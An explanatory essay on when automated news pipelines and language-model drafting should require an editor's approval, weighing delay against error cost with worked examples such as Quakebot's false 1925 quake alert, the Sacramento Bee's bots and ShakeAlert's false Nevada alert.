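# When automated publishing needs a person's approval first

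## How automated publishing works and where a person can check it

Automated publishing is the use of software to turn source material into published text. The source may be a table of prices, a company's results or the transcript of a council meeting. News organisations, alert apps and data companies do a good deal of it. The software, called an automated pipeline, takes in source material, writes an item and can publish it with no further human action. Many publishers still involve a person. Sign-off means that a person has to approve each item before it appears, and can change or block it. Unattended publication means that an item goes out without anyone having looked at it. The press-criticism magazine Columbia Journalism Review defined automated journalism as the unattended case, in which people play no part after the initial programming. In practice people are involved at several points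 in the pipeline, and what they can catch depends a lot on which point it is.

### From feed to correction

In an invented example, a data supplier releases the average gas price in each US state every Monday. Ohio's figure this week is $3.10, down from $3.19 last week.

The pipeline first fetches the table, which is its source feed. Selecting the stories needs only a simple rule, which is to write about every state where the publisher owns a newspaper. For the writing step, Mike Stucka, a former data editor at the newspaper chain Gannett, gives a template for this kind of story in OpenNews' *Choose Your Own Mad Libs*. The template is a fixed sentence with gaps for the state and the price, plus a series of conditions that choose the word for the price change. A rise of more than 8 cents is "leaping" and a smaller one is "rising". A change of about a cent either way is "flat". A drop of less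 than 8 cents is "falling" and a larger one is "plummeting". The Ohio item therefore reads, "Gas prices in Ohio averaged $3.10 in the week ending Monday, plummeting 9 cents from a week earlier."

The software then runs automatic checks. It might test whether the price is between $1.50 and $8, and whether it moved by more than 50 cents in a week. If the item passes, the pipeline publishes it on a website or sends it as a push alert. A push alert is a message that goes straight to phones or trading screens, and nobody can fully retract it. The last stage is correction. If the supplier revises Ohio's figure on Tuesday, the software or an editor has to replace the text and tell readers.

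Selecting items is trivial when the source is a price table and much harder when it is the open web. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a pipeline, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that extracted 274 possible leads from a week of articles and scored each for newsworthiness. A reporter on the beat, who was also one of the authors, rescored 20 of them. The average scores were close (3.27 for the pipeline, 3.47 for the reporter), but the two gave the same score only about 27 percent of the time. The pipeline gave high ratings to half of the leads that the reporter rated highly, and the reporter agreed with half of the pipeline's high ratings. Twenty items and one reporter are thin evidence, and much better models now exist. With any model, though, a person who approves items at the end of the process never sees the ones dropped during selection.

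### Templates and language models

A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text and composes sentences freely. Given the Ohio figures, it might write that drivers got some relief as gas fell 9 cents to $3.10, the lowest price since March, after refineries came back on line. That is nicer to read, but the details about March and the refineries were not in the feed.

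If the supplier had typed the wrong price and the pipeline had repeated it, that would be a source error. The refineries, if untrue, are a generation error, a mistake the software adds to correct source material. *AI-powered journalism*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk, gives a real example of each. United Robots, a Swedish company that supplies template-written stories, got football scores wrong, so the headlines were wrong too. At another Swedish company, Monok, the software changed "7 years-old" to "70 years-old" and turned a Palestinian student at Harvard into a Greek one. Monok's editors caught both mistakes before publication.

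Most errors in template-written stories come from the source data, because templates mostly copy it. Stucka says, "If the data is wrong, the stories will be wrong, too." Diakopoulos (2019), in *Automated Content Production*, also traces most errors in such systems to their data. But templates can also introduce errors. In July 2015 an automated story from the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, reported that Netflix's share price was down when it was up. Netflix had split each share into seven, and the software had no rule for stock splits. Diakopoulos classes this as a data problem, but if the raw prices were right, the software introduced the error. Stucka's short template, taken literally, would also print "plummeting -9 cents" unless someone changed it to remove the minus sign.

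The main difference between templates and language models is how they fail. A template error comes from a faulty rule, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do, and one repair ends it. United Robots made this its selling point in INMA's *Pragmatic approach to natural language generation delivers reliable robot journalism* (2020), saying that its engineers can find out why a rule-based text went wrong, which is very hard with machine-learned text. The company was advertising, but its reasoning holds. A language model may produce different output from the same input on different days, as a research manager at Thomson Reuters told a colleague in an interview that Gupta (2025) reproduces in *From lab to newsroom*. A clean test run is therefore weaker evidence of future reliability for a language model than for a template. A language model that works from a bad feed can also repeat the source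 error and add one of its own.

Templates once produced better prose as well. In *Comparing Computational Architectures for Automated Journalism* (2022), five experts judged 100 texts and rated the template output above that of every other system, including neural ones, for both fluency and meaning. Language models have improved in the four years since and have surely ended the advantage in fluency, but templates still have the advantage of being predictable.

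Over roughly a decade, newsrooms moved from generating stories from data to using language models. Weather forecasts and financial terminals had automated text early. Sport came next with StatsMonkey, a Northwestern University project that wrote up games, according to *How Automated Journalism Works*, part of a guide from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The Los Angeles Times built a bot for earthquakes. AP automated its company earnings stories in July 2014 and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000, by the Tow Center's account. McClatchy, a US newspaper chain, started a bot for Miami home sales in 2021. By spring 2026 it was using a language-model tool to turn its reporters' finished stories into summaries and new versions, and more than 30 journalists at the Sacramento Bee refused to put their names to the results, TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists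 Revolt Against AI* reported. By 2025, Reuters journalists were approving business alerts that a language model had drafted. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database of about 30 outlets that have built their whole workflow around AI. Daily News, a platform for AI-written local papers that opened in October 2026, had 45 titles by early December, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* found that eleven of them carried a label saying they had no local editor yet.

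### Where a person can stand

Requiring a person to approve every item is the most demanding arrangement. At *Journal Métro* in Montreal, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud verifies each AI-written draft before it runs, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*. This check can stop both kinds of error before publication, but it is far better at catching invented details than errors in the source data. An editor who compares the text with the Ohio figures can see that they don't mention refineries. But if the supplier swapped two digits and sent $3.01, the item would report a fall of 18 cents, and the editor would approve it because the text would match the feed and only a second source would expose the mistake.

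Sign-off also takes time, though how much depends on the publisher. At one minute per item, AP's 3,000 earnings stories would take 50 hours a quarter, which is not much for a news agency. United Robots was sending out hundreds of thousands of texts a month in 2020, and its customers published almost all of them unchecked. Checking 200,000 texts at the same pace would take about twenty people a month of full-time work. A one-minute check may also not catch much. Tow Center's *For News Organizations* passes on the advice that editors should check every story when a system first goes live, with the warning that even this isn't error-free. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argue in *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in newsrooms, that editorial judgment can gradually shift to language models without anyone deciding that it should. One cause they name is automation bias, people's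 tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. An editor who does this still approves the story, but the model has in effect made the decision.

It takes less staff time to have an editor check only the items picked out by a hold rule, an automatic rule that stops certain items before publication. AP has one for wild anomalies in its data, and Diakopoulos's example is a stock that drops by 90 percent. The 50-cent limit in the Ohio pipeline would work the same way, stopping a mistyped $2.10 but letting $3.01 through. Hold rules catch only the kinds of anomaly that somebody anticipated. A seven-for-one stock split, for example, makes an unadjusted share price look about 86 percent lower, so a limit set at 90 percent would miss it. With language models, the rule can compare each number in the text with the feed, but this would not catch the refineries example, which contains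 no number. Some publishers use a second model as the check. At Redazione Zero, an Italian news site, separate AI verifiers can block an article, Kahn reports, though no person then approves the ones that pass.

An editor can also approve the template in advance. The Norwegian News Agency went through at least 70 or 80 versions of its football software before launch, with sports editors testing and adjusting it. They also decided that the software should write no story about a match in which something exceptional happened. Stucka built a small function that saved a sample sentence from every path through a template, so that an editor could read the "plummeting" version even in a week without a steep fall. This kind of approval is good for catching wrong verbs, missing units and absurd percentages, but it can't catch next month's bad data or a change in a feed's format. It is also tiring to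 do well. The investigative newsroom ProPublica once had 52,000 automatically written narratives to edit, and Diakopoulos quotes ProPublica's Scott Klein as saying that editing one of them "does not mean you've edited them all." The method mostly fails for language models, because an editor can approve the instructions in advance but not the sentences, which haven't been written yet.

Checking a sample is a middle option. RADAR, a British service that turns public data into local stories, could produce 250 local versions of a story from one template, and its staff checked about one story in ten. If one town's figure is wrong, a one-in-ten sample has a 10 percent chance of including it. Even a perfect reader therefore has a catch rate (the share of serious errors found before publication) of no more than 10 percent for isolated errors. If the template garbles 20 of the 250 versions, the sample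 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one, which is enough to reveal the problem. Sampling therefore works better for templates, whose faults tend to repeat, than for language models, many of whose errors appear only once.

The remaining option is review after publication, which can't keep errors from the first readers. Redazione Zero relies on it heavily: readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and the publisher, Emilio Salmeri, rules on corrections himself. Abu-Fadel reports four corrections so far. That could mean few errors or few complaints, and nobody has audited the site to find out which. Later review does limit how long an error stays up, and correcting a faulty template can keep the error out of the next thousand articles. But correcting a push alert comes too late for everyone who has already read it. The journalism institute Poynter's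 *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows publication without prior review if the tool has clear safeguards and editors monitor it regularly.

### Output classes

A publisher has to decide beforehand, for whole groups of items, whether a person should review them, because deciding item by item would require someone to look at each one. An output class is a group of items alike in subject, source and the harm they would probably do if wrong. Some publishers already work this way. Tucson Daily Brief, in Arizona, automatically publishes routine items gathered from other sites' feeds and has a person review higher-stakes coverage. Redazione Zero bans crime and court reporting.

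The classes to examine are these:

- alerts about earthquakes, fires and other hazards
- reports of deaths, shootings and other violence
- statements about named people and businesses
- company results and market alerts
- routine items on sport, weather, traffic and property sales
- accounts of public meetings
- summaries and rewrites of stories that a reporter has already written

These categories overlap. A summary of a council meeting is fairly safe to publish, but if it reports that a resident accused a named builder of fraud, it belongs with the statements about named people. Unless a hold rule checks for names, the pipeline will publish the accusation with the rest of the summary.

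## Weighing the cost of delay against the cost of error

Requiring sign-off for a class of items prevents some errors, but it delays every item in that class and takes up an editor's time. A publisher can use simple arithmetic to work out when this trade is worth making.

Let p be the chance that an item is seriously wrong, and H the error cost, meaning the harm a wrong item does once it is out. If nobody looks, the expected harm per item is p × H. A reviewer finds a share c of the serious errors (the catch rate), so with sign-off the expected harm falls to p × (1 − c) × H. The saving is p × c × H. Against it stand the delay cost D, which is the value a correct item loses by waiting, and W, the cost of the reviewer's time. Sign-off pays when

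p × c × H > D + W

It's easy to forget that D falls on every correct item too. If one alert in a thousand is wrong, 999 correct alerts go out late for the sake of the one, and the reviewer may miss that one anyway. (Strictly, a wrong item loses nothing by being late, so D should be multiplied by 1 − p. With p at a few percent this hardly matters.)

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. In 1986, the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a break-even point between inspecting no incoming parts and inspecting all of them (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017). If nothing distinguishes the parts before inspection, the cost comparison is the same for each one, so inspecting half of them is never the cheapest choice. But Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* points out. A publisher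 has no such later test, so a bad item published without approval reaches readers.

### Three worked examples

All the figures here are invented.

| Item | p | c | H | p × c × H | D + W | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company results headline | 0.001 | 0.5 | $50,000 | $25 | $100 | Publish unattended |
| Shooting alert | 0.05 | 0.8 | $20,000 | $800 | $55 | Wait for sign-off |
| Earthquake report, reviewer sees only the feed | 0.001 | 0.05 | $100,000 | $5 | $20 | Publish unattended |
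| Earthquake report, reviewer has a second source | 0.001 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $90 | $20 | Wait for sign-off |

The results headline should be published without sign-off because errors are rare and traders pay for speed. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $50 a headline on average. Sign-off becomes worthwhile if the error rate rises above 0.4%, so if a change in the feed's format starts garbling one headline in a hundred, a person should approve each headline until someone has fixed the problem.

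In this example, a wrong shooting alert does less harm than a wrong results headline, but it is fifty times as likely. Requiring sign-off is much better here than publishing automatically.

The earthquake report is about a false feed, in which a sensor network or an agency's server sends out a quake that never happened. As with the mistyped gas price, a reviewer who sees only the feed will nearly always approve the item, so sign-off loses $15 each time. If the same reviewer can look at a second agency's readings, sign-off gains $70. The second source has to be independent, since two websites that copied the same feed are really one source. (These figures are for a news report after the event. A warning that has to arrive before the shaking would have a far higher D.)

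### What makes an error expensive

H depends on how many people the item reaches and what they do with it, how long it stays uncorrected, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A case from September 2008 illustrates all of these factors. A December 2002 Chicago Tribune story about the bankruptcy filing of United Airlines' parent company appeared on a Florida newspaper's website. Google's news crawler indexed it as new because the only date it found with the article was September 7, 2008, according to Google's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008). The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found the article and posted a summary to Bloomberg's professional service at about 10:53.

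*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs what happened next. The airline's shares started to fall sharply at about 10:57 and hit $3.00 at 11:00, 76 percent below the previous close. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg carried the airline's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. At the low point, the airline had lost about $1.2 billion in market value, and shares in four other airlines had fallen by 26 to 32 percent.

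Probably few people saw the summary by the standards of a news app, but they could trade on it within seconds, so counting readers is a poor way to estimate H. Time to correction mattered less than one might expect, because the price hit bottom seven minutes after the summary appeared. Even a very fast correction, at 11:05, would have come too late for anyone who sold at $3.00. The harm from other errors builds up slowly, and a false accusation in a web archive can keep losing someone jobs for years.

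The damage was also only partly reversible. The shares closed 11.2 percent down and returned on the seventh day to the level the researchers' pricing model predicted. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* reported that Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, which left people who had sold at the bottom stuck with their losses. The $1.2 billion overstates the lasting harm, since most of it came back the same day and buyers gained what the panicked sellers lost.

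A quick check against the current share price would have caught this error. The old article mentioned a price of 97 cents, but the stock was trading at about $12.

### Holding only the doubtful items

So far every item in a class has had the same p. If the software can tell which items are doubtful, a publisher can hold just those. The standard method is Chow's rule, developed in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the modern form, in which a system should decline to decide a case when the expected loss from deciding is at least as large as the loss from declining. In publishing, declining means passing the item to a person who catches a share c of the errors. An item should therefore wait when its own p is above (D + W) ÷ (c × H).

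Checking only the items that software marks as doubtful can be worthwhile even when checking the whole class isn't. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 results headlines are wrong, and the software marks 200 headlines as doubtful, including 5 of the wrong ones. Among the marked headlines, the chance of error, p, is 2.5 percent, so each check saves $625 on average and costs $100. An editor should read those 200 and let the other 9,800 publish without review.

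Marking by software helps much less with the shooting alerts. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 alerts are wrong and the software marks 200, including 25 of the wrong ones. The 800 unmarked alerts still contain 25 errors, so checking an unmarked alert saves $500 on average and costs $55. All 1,000 alerts should therefore wait for approval, and the marks are useful only for deciding which to read first.

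The required confidence can be very high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of threshold for language models that can either act or hand a case to a person. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should act only when it is at least 75 percent sure. For the shooting alert, with its invented figures, the threshold is about 99.7 percent. To learn whether three in a thousand items with a score of 99.7 are in fact wrong, someone would have to check thousands of them.

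Chow's rule fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) criticizes the rule mainly for needing exact probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. Google's crawler, for example, found one date and no sign that it was wrong, so a rule that held only doubtful articles would have let this one through. Such a rule often misses source errors, because a score for how well the text matches the feed doesn't show whether the feed is true.

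Language models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs reported confidence of 80 or more out of 100 in 72 percent of their wrong answers. Under a provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, the share was about 50 percent. Even at the lower figure, a publisher that held only items scoring below 80 for review would miss about half the errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the specialised software for checking other models' text also made 10 to 30 percent of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above.

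Missing information makes this worse. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the correct answer from medical questions and left "insufficient information" as an option. Even the best models chose that option less than 40 percent of the time, and many of the wrong answers came with high confidence. A news feed with an empty field creates a similar situation. Models can also be confidently wrong when they know the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model could reliably answer and changed the wording around them. Between 10 and 40 percent of the resulting false answers were above the best available certainty threshold. Those were small models from 2024, but the newer results suggest the same problem.

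Confidence scores that are very inaccurate as probabilities can still put items in a useful order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62 percent chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and settled 9 of them, about 10 percent. Yet a conjecture it went on to settle had a higher score than one it didn't about 71 percent of the time. That's good enough to decide which items an editor reads first, though a publisher should test the ranking on its own material. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the unusual task of guessing which answer a seventeen-year-old wrote, and reports that confidence was useless or misleading for five of them, including three for which it would have led people to check the wrong answers.

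Asking more models for a second opinion helps less than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so better models may not fix this. A second model that reads the same feed is also not a fully independent check.

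### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

An editor catches a smaller share of errors when more items are waiting, because they have less time for each one.

Suppose the shooting alerts arrive at random, a check takes two minutes on average with a standard deviation of two minutes, and the one reviewer is busy half the time. The standard queueing formula, which *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies to the review of AI output, gives an average wait of two minutes before the check begins. The check brings the average delay to four minutes. If that delay accounts for the $50 delay cost in the example and W is the other $5, sign-off gains $745 per alert.

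When a big story breaks, alerts come in nearly twice as fast, and the reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time. The average wait rises from two minutes to 38. At the same price per minute, the delay costs $500, and the gain from sign-off drops to $295. The reviewer could get rid of the queue by cutting each check to one minute. If that lowers c from 0.8 to 0.5, the share of errors that get through rises from a fifth to a half, but the gain is about $474, so rushing is the better choice.

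Bartolucci and Vivo's main point about review is that a sensible reviewer under pressure checks fewer items, and checks them less thoroughly, even without laziness or automation bias. In one of their calculations, more of the drafts become risky, which makes reviewers busier, and the level of risk at which a draft gets any check rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. These numbers come from a model whose inputs they chose, but it is believable that the threshold rises as reviewers get busier. Newsrooms are vulnerable to this because alerts pile up during breaking news, when early information is also least reliable.

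Some evidence from patent examination suggests that hurried review may let more errors through. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) describes Frakes and Wasserman's study of 1.4 million US patent applications. Examiners at a senior pay grade, who get fewer hours per application, had a 29 percent higher grant rate than those at a junior one. A grant isn't necessarily a mistake, and the grades differ in experience as well as time, so the gap alone doesn't prove that haste lets bad patents through.

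A publisher can therefore truthfully announce that a person approves every item while c is close to zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this argument about software, where review capacity doesn't grow just because machines write more code, and where requiring human approval doesn't show how closely anyone looks. When c is zero, sign-off is worse than publishing without review, because the same errors go out and every item is delayed.

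The better response to a full queue is to choose what goes into it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that if reviewers can check only a fixed number of items, giving them the items with the largest expected saving leads to the lowest expected cost. Each extra check is worth no more than the one before. The method in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) also accounts for congestion, weighing the harm from unchecked posts against the delay that one more post would cause. In a newsroom, that would mean dropping sports items from the queue on the night of a shooting. If there are still too many shooting alerts to check, some can stay unpublished. In the example, publishing an alert without review has an expected error cost of $1,000, so it should go out unchecked only if a correct alert is worth more than about $1,050 to readers.

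### Harm to one person, convenience for many

Some people will object to the rule because it adds up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a million people receive the shooting alert and each would pay a tenth of a cent to have it a few minutes sooner. D is then $1,000, more than the $800 that sign-off saves. Under the rule, the alert should go out without sign-off, even though one in twenty such alerts is seriously wrong and might name an innocent person as the gunman.

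The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses a well-known example to argue against this kind of adding up. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, getting extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means cutting off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. His theory, contractualism, tests a principle by whether any single person could reasonably reject it. No viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't pool theirs. But Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the passage during that summer's tournament and doubted, with some humour, that it matched commonly held moral convictions.

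Publishing differs from the transmitter room because the harm is only a risk. If each of 10,000 items has a one in 10,000 chance of falsely accusing somebody, each person named has only a weak complaint in advance, but the chance that at least one of them will be falsely accused is 63 percent. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that people whose fate is already settled have a full-strength complaint, even when nobody can yet tell who they are. That seems to apply to an item awaiting release, because its text already exists and whom it falsely accuses, if anyone, is already determined.

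Taken too far, the objection would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, whom a careful driver kills by accident. If Bob's death were enough to reject any principle that permits driving, nobody could drive. By the same reasoning, nobody could report crime, because editors too sometimes approve false accusations.

A more modest answer is to keep the arithmetic but add a limit. A publisher can require sign-off for any item that accuses a named person of a crime, whatever D is, and use the rule for everything else. One needn't be a contractualist to accept this. According to the encyclopedia, many rule consequentialists, who judge rules by their overall results, would also rescue Jones. In the example with a million readers, the limit costs $205 an alert, and I think most editors would pay that.

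The limit is much harder to defend when the delay could seriously hurt someone. If a gunman is still at large, a person walking towards him has as strong a complaint as the man wrongly named. The publisher could send the location at once and hold the name until someone approves it.

### Putting a number on H

The other obvious objection is that nobody knows H. What does it cost to tell a town, wrongly, that a child has died?

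Firms sometimes put a price on errors. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of a content-moderation mistake from the customers a company would lose over it. In their experiments, a human review cost about 64 percent as much as a mistake. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer is worth paying only when an item has more than a 64 percent chance of being wrong. That may be right for the company's finances, but the calculation omits the harm to the person an abusive post targets. A publisher that counts only lost subscribers will also set H far too low for errors that harm people who were never its readers.

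A rough estimate of H is often enough. Sign-off for the shooting alert is worthwhile if H is above $1,375, so the guess of $20,000 could be fourteen times too high without changing the decision. For the results headline, sign-off is worthwhile only if H is above $200,000, which is four times the guess. An editor who can't estimate the cost of an error can usually tell whether it is above or below a threshold like these. If reviewers have time for only fifty items a day, the editor only needs to rank the items by expected saving.

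The objection is strongest where a few errors are far worse than the rest. Suppose one wrong results headline in 5,000 costs a billion dollars. With p at 0.001, that is one headline in five million, so a publisher could run its pipeline for decades and never see it. But it adds $200,000 to the average H, which is enough to reverse the decision for the whole class. Ordinary checking won't reveal how common such errors are, but the publisher can separate out the headlines that could cause them, such as those about bankruptcies and trading halts, and hold those for approval.

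## Automated alerts about earthquakes, fires and other hazards

Earthquakes and wildfires suit automation because the facts are mostly numbers, an official agency releases them within minutes, and readers want them immediately. But automated alerts usually depend on a single official feed, so they can repeat its errors. The best-known case involves Quakebot, software that the Los Angeles Times has used since about 2012. It writes short posts from earthquake emails sent by the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes.

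### Quakebot

On June 29, 1925, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake killed 13 people in Santa Barbara, California. AP's *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* says that in June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were using new information to correct the quake's recorded location. The USGS software that sends earthquake emails misread the date on the revised record and changed the year to 2025. It emailed subscribers about the quake at 4:49 p.m. on June 21, according to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*. Quakebot turned the email into a post, and a Los Angeles Times account tweeted the news.

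The newspaper reacted quickly, updating the post by 4:55 to say the report was wrong, according to the update log reproduced by iMediaEthics, a site that covers press ethics. Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017) reported that soon after sending the alert, the USGS tweeted that it was false, but took about an hour to email a correction.

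It's unclear whether anyone approved the post. A spokesperson for the paper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. Gizmodo's *Robot Journalist Accidentally Reports on Earthquake from 1925* calls the post an "automatically published article" but gives no evidence. An older piece on journalism.co.uk, *Robot reporters*, also describes a Quakebot item as auto-published. But the Times employee it quotes, Ben Welsh, says only that the software posts items "into our blogging platform", which could mean as drafts. Two accounts from 2014, discussed below, describe drafts that wait for a person. The paper therefore probably required a person's approval, but the spokesperson described only the policy, not what happened that afternoon.

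The newspaper called the tweet "an automated tweet", and CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017) describes it the same way. That may mean that nobody saw it before it was sent, or that the software sent it after an editor had released the post.

Few other news organisations reacted to the email because it dated the earthquake June 29, 2025, according to *California earthquake alarm sounded*, a news report from the time. A Los Angeles Times editor might not have seen that date. Quakebot's 2014 template gave a weekday and a time but no year, and if the 2017 version was the same, an editor would have had to open the original email to see the year. An automatic check that rejected earthquakes dated in the future would have caught the error.

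Other clues came from outside the email. People who feel a large quake usually post about it before the official alert arrives, and AP noted that nobody had posted about this one. The false quake also never appeared on the USGS website. The newspaper later pointed out that Los Angeles would have felt a real quake before the emails came, so an editor there could have doubted the alert simply because the building hadn't shaken.

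Quakebot had become famous for its speed three years earlier. Early on March 17, 2014, a real earthquake woke Ken Schwencke, the programmer who built it. He found a draft waiting, glanced over it and pressed publish. "I think we had it up within three minutes," he told Slate (2014). It may have been closer to five, because the post timed the quake at 6:25 a.m. and, according to CJR's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake* (2014), appeared at 6:30. That was three minutes ahead of the Los Angeles Daily News, and the paper beat its local newspaper rivals even though a person had to approve the post. The supposedly auto-published item in *Robot reporters* took eight minutes.

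Schwencke's approval was useful because he had felt the quake and knew the alert wasn't false, but he couldn't check the magnitude. He told an interviewer in WFAE's *Breaking News* (2014) that the first USGS figure was 4.7. The post repeated that number, and the later figure was 4.4. A sensible template would call the first number preliminary, since waiting for the final one would defeat the purpose of the post. Schwencke also approved the post quickly, partly because the earthquake had woken him. A newspaper that wants the same speed for a distant quake at 4 a.m. needs someone on duty.

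### The Sacramento Bee's bots

The Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy newspaper, has one bot for earthquakes and another for wildfires. Both published false reports in the same week of March 2026.

On the evening of Monday, March 23, the USGS's automatic system reported several earthquakes in Northern California that hadn't happened. Their magnitudes ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The Bee's earthquake bot wrote up several of them, including a magnitude 3.7 quake 53 miles off the coast near Bonny Doon. An editor would have had no reason to doubt that item, because quakes of that size are routine in California and people wouldn't expect to feel one that far offshore.

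The USGS soon removed the false quakes from its website, but SFist found the Bee's posts still live at least two days later, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed. The original error came from the USGS and was hard for the Bee to avoid. But the Bee was at fault for leaving the posts up, because the information needed to correct them was one click away.

The wildfire bot made a more serious error, reporting a 500-acre fire in Ventura County, near Los Angeles, that didn't exist. In Hoodline's *Correction* (2026), Ed Fletcher, an information officer at the state fire agency, Cal Fire, said the bot had taken an incident in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and placed it in Southern California as the "Santa Fire". SFist thought the bot had confused Ventura County with Valencia County, New Mexico, where a 500-acre fire had broken out on Wednesday. But Hoodline dates the false report to Tuesday morning,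 and if that's right, the Wednesday fire can't explain it.

The Bee blamed "a system error" from data provided by the National Interagency Fire Center, the federal body that coordinates wildfire response, in its correction. The center could have sent a bad record (a source error), or the bot could have misread a good one (a generation error). None of these accounts reproduces the original record. If the record included the fire's correct coordinates, an automatic check that they lay inside Ventura County would have blocked the item.

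Cal Fire noticed the report and told the Bee, which replaced the text with a correction. By then Hoodline, a local news site, had published a story based on the Bee's item, and it had to retract that too. Anyone who checked the Bee's report against Hoodline's would have found that they agreed, but only because both came from the same faulty item.

SFist reported that the two bots produce dozens of posts a day, one for every notification. Checking sixty posts at two minutes each would take two hours of staff time, which the Bee could manage. Checks on small earthquakes would mostly be a waste of time, because the editor would have only the USGS data to check them against. For fires, the editor could look at Cal Fire's list of current incidents within the two minutes, which would probably have exposed the Ventura County mistake.

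### ShakeAlert

Earthquake warnings, unlike news posts about earthquakes, can't wait a few minutes. ShakeAlert, the USGS's early-warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, detects earthquakes once they begin and warns people farther away before the strong shaking reaches them. When a magnitude 5.7 quake struck east of Carson City, Nevada, in December 2024, ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the quake began. The message gave the correct magnitude and a location that was off by only about three miles, according to ShakeAlert's summary (2024).

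Requiring a person's approval would make an earthquake early-warning system nearly useless. Even a ten-second review would use up most or all of the warning time for the people closest to the quake, who are usually in the most danger. The software instead checks whether several stations detect shaking, because a passing truck or a failing part may trigger one seismometer, but several are unlikely to be triggered together by chance.

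Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of sending a false signal in a given minute. If the stations fail independently, the chance that five particular stations all send one in the same minute is one in a thousand trillion. But if three of them share a communications line that has a one in 1,000 chance of corrupting all three signals, the chance that the line and the other two stations fail together is about one in a billion, which is a million times higher.

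Just after 8:07 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City that had not happened. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to drop and take cover. The automatic summary (ShakeAlert, 2025) shows that the system used five stations and forecast that shaking would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds.

According to the preliminary explanation in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the five stations produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centers. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The stations' apparent agreement therefore came from three separate faults. The software had safeguards against such false signals, but they weren't good enough. Graff's *After False Earthquake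 Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reports that Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley lab that helps run the system, said the software should have thrown out the bad data.

ShakeAlert still had a good record for a system with no human check. It had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*, and this was its first alert for a quake that never happened. Its false-alert rate was therefore about 0.6 percent. Delaying a warning for a person's approval could leave people standing beside a falling bookcase, which is worse than the fright and the minute under a table that a false warning causes. Publishing without approval is the right choice unless false alerts become common enough that people start ignoring them.

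Newsrooms have less reason than phone alert systems to send out these warnings without a person's approval. KQED found that at least one television station, KTVU in the Bay Area, reported the false quake as news. A news report can't give anyone the seconds of warning that the phone alert was meant to give, so a newsroom loses little by waiting to find out whether anybody felt shaking.

Accounts differ on how long the cancellation took. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports several minutes. FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reports roughly an hour, but also that the quake disappeared from the USGS's pages within moments. They may have been timing different steps. The deletion is the useful step for a newsroom, because software can detect it long before an agency drafts a public statement.

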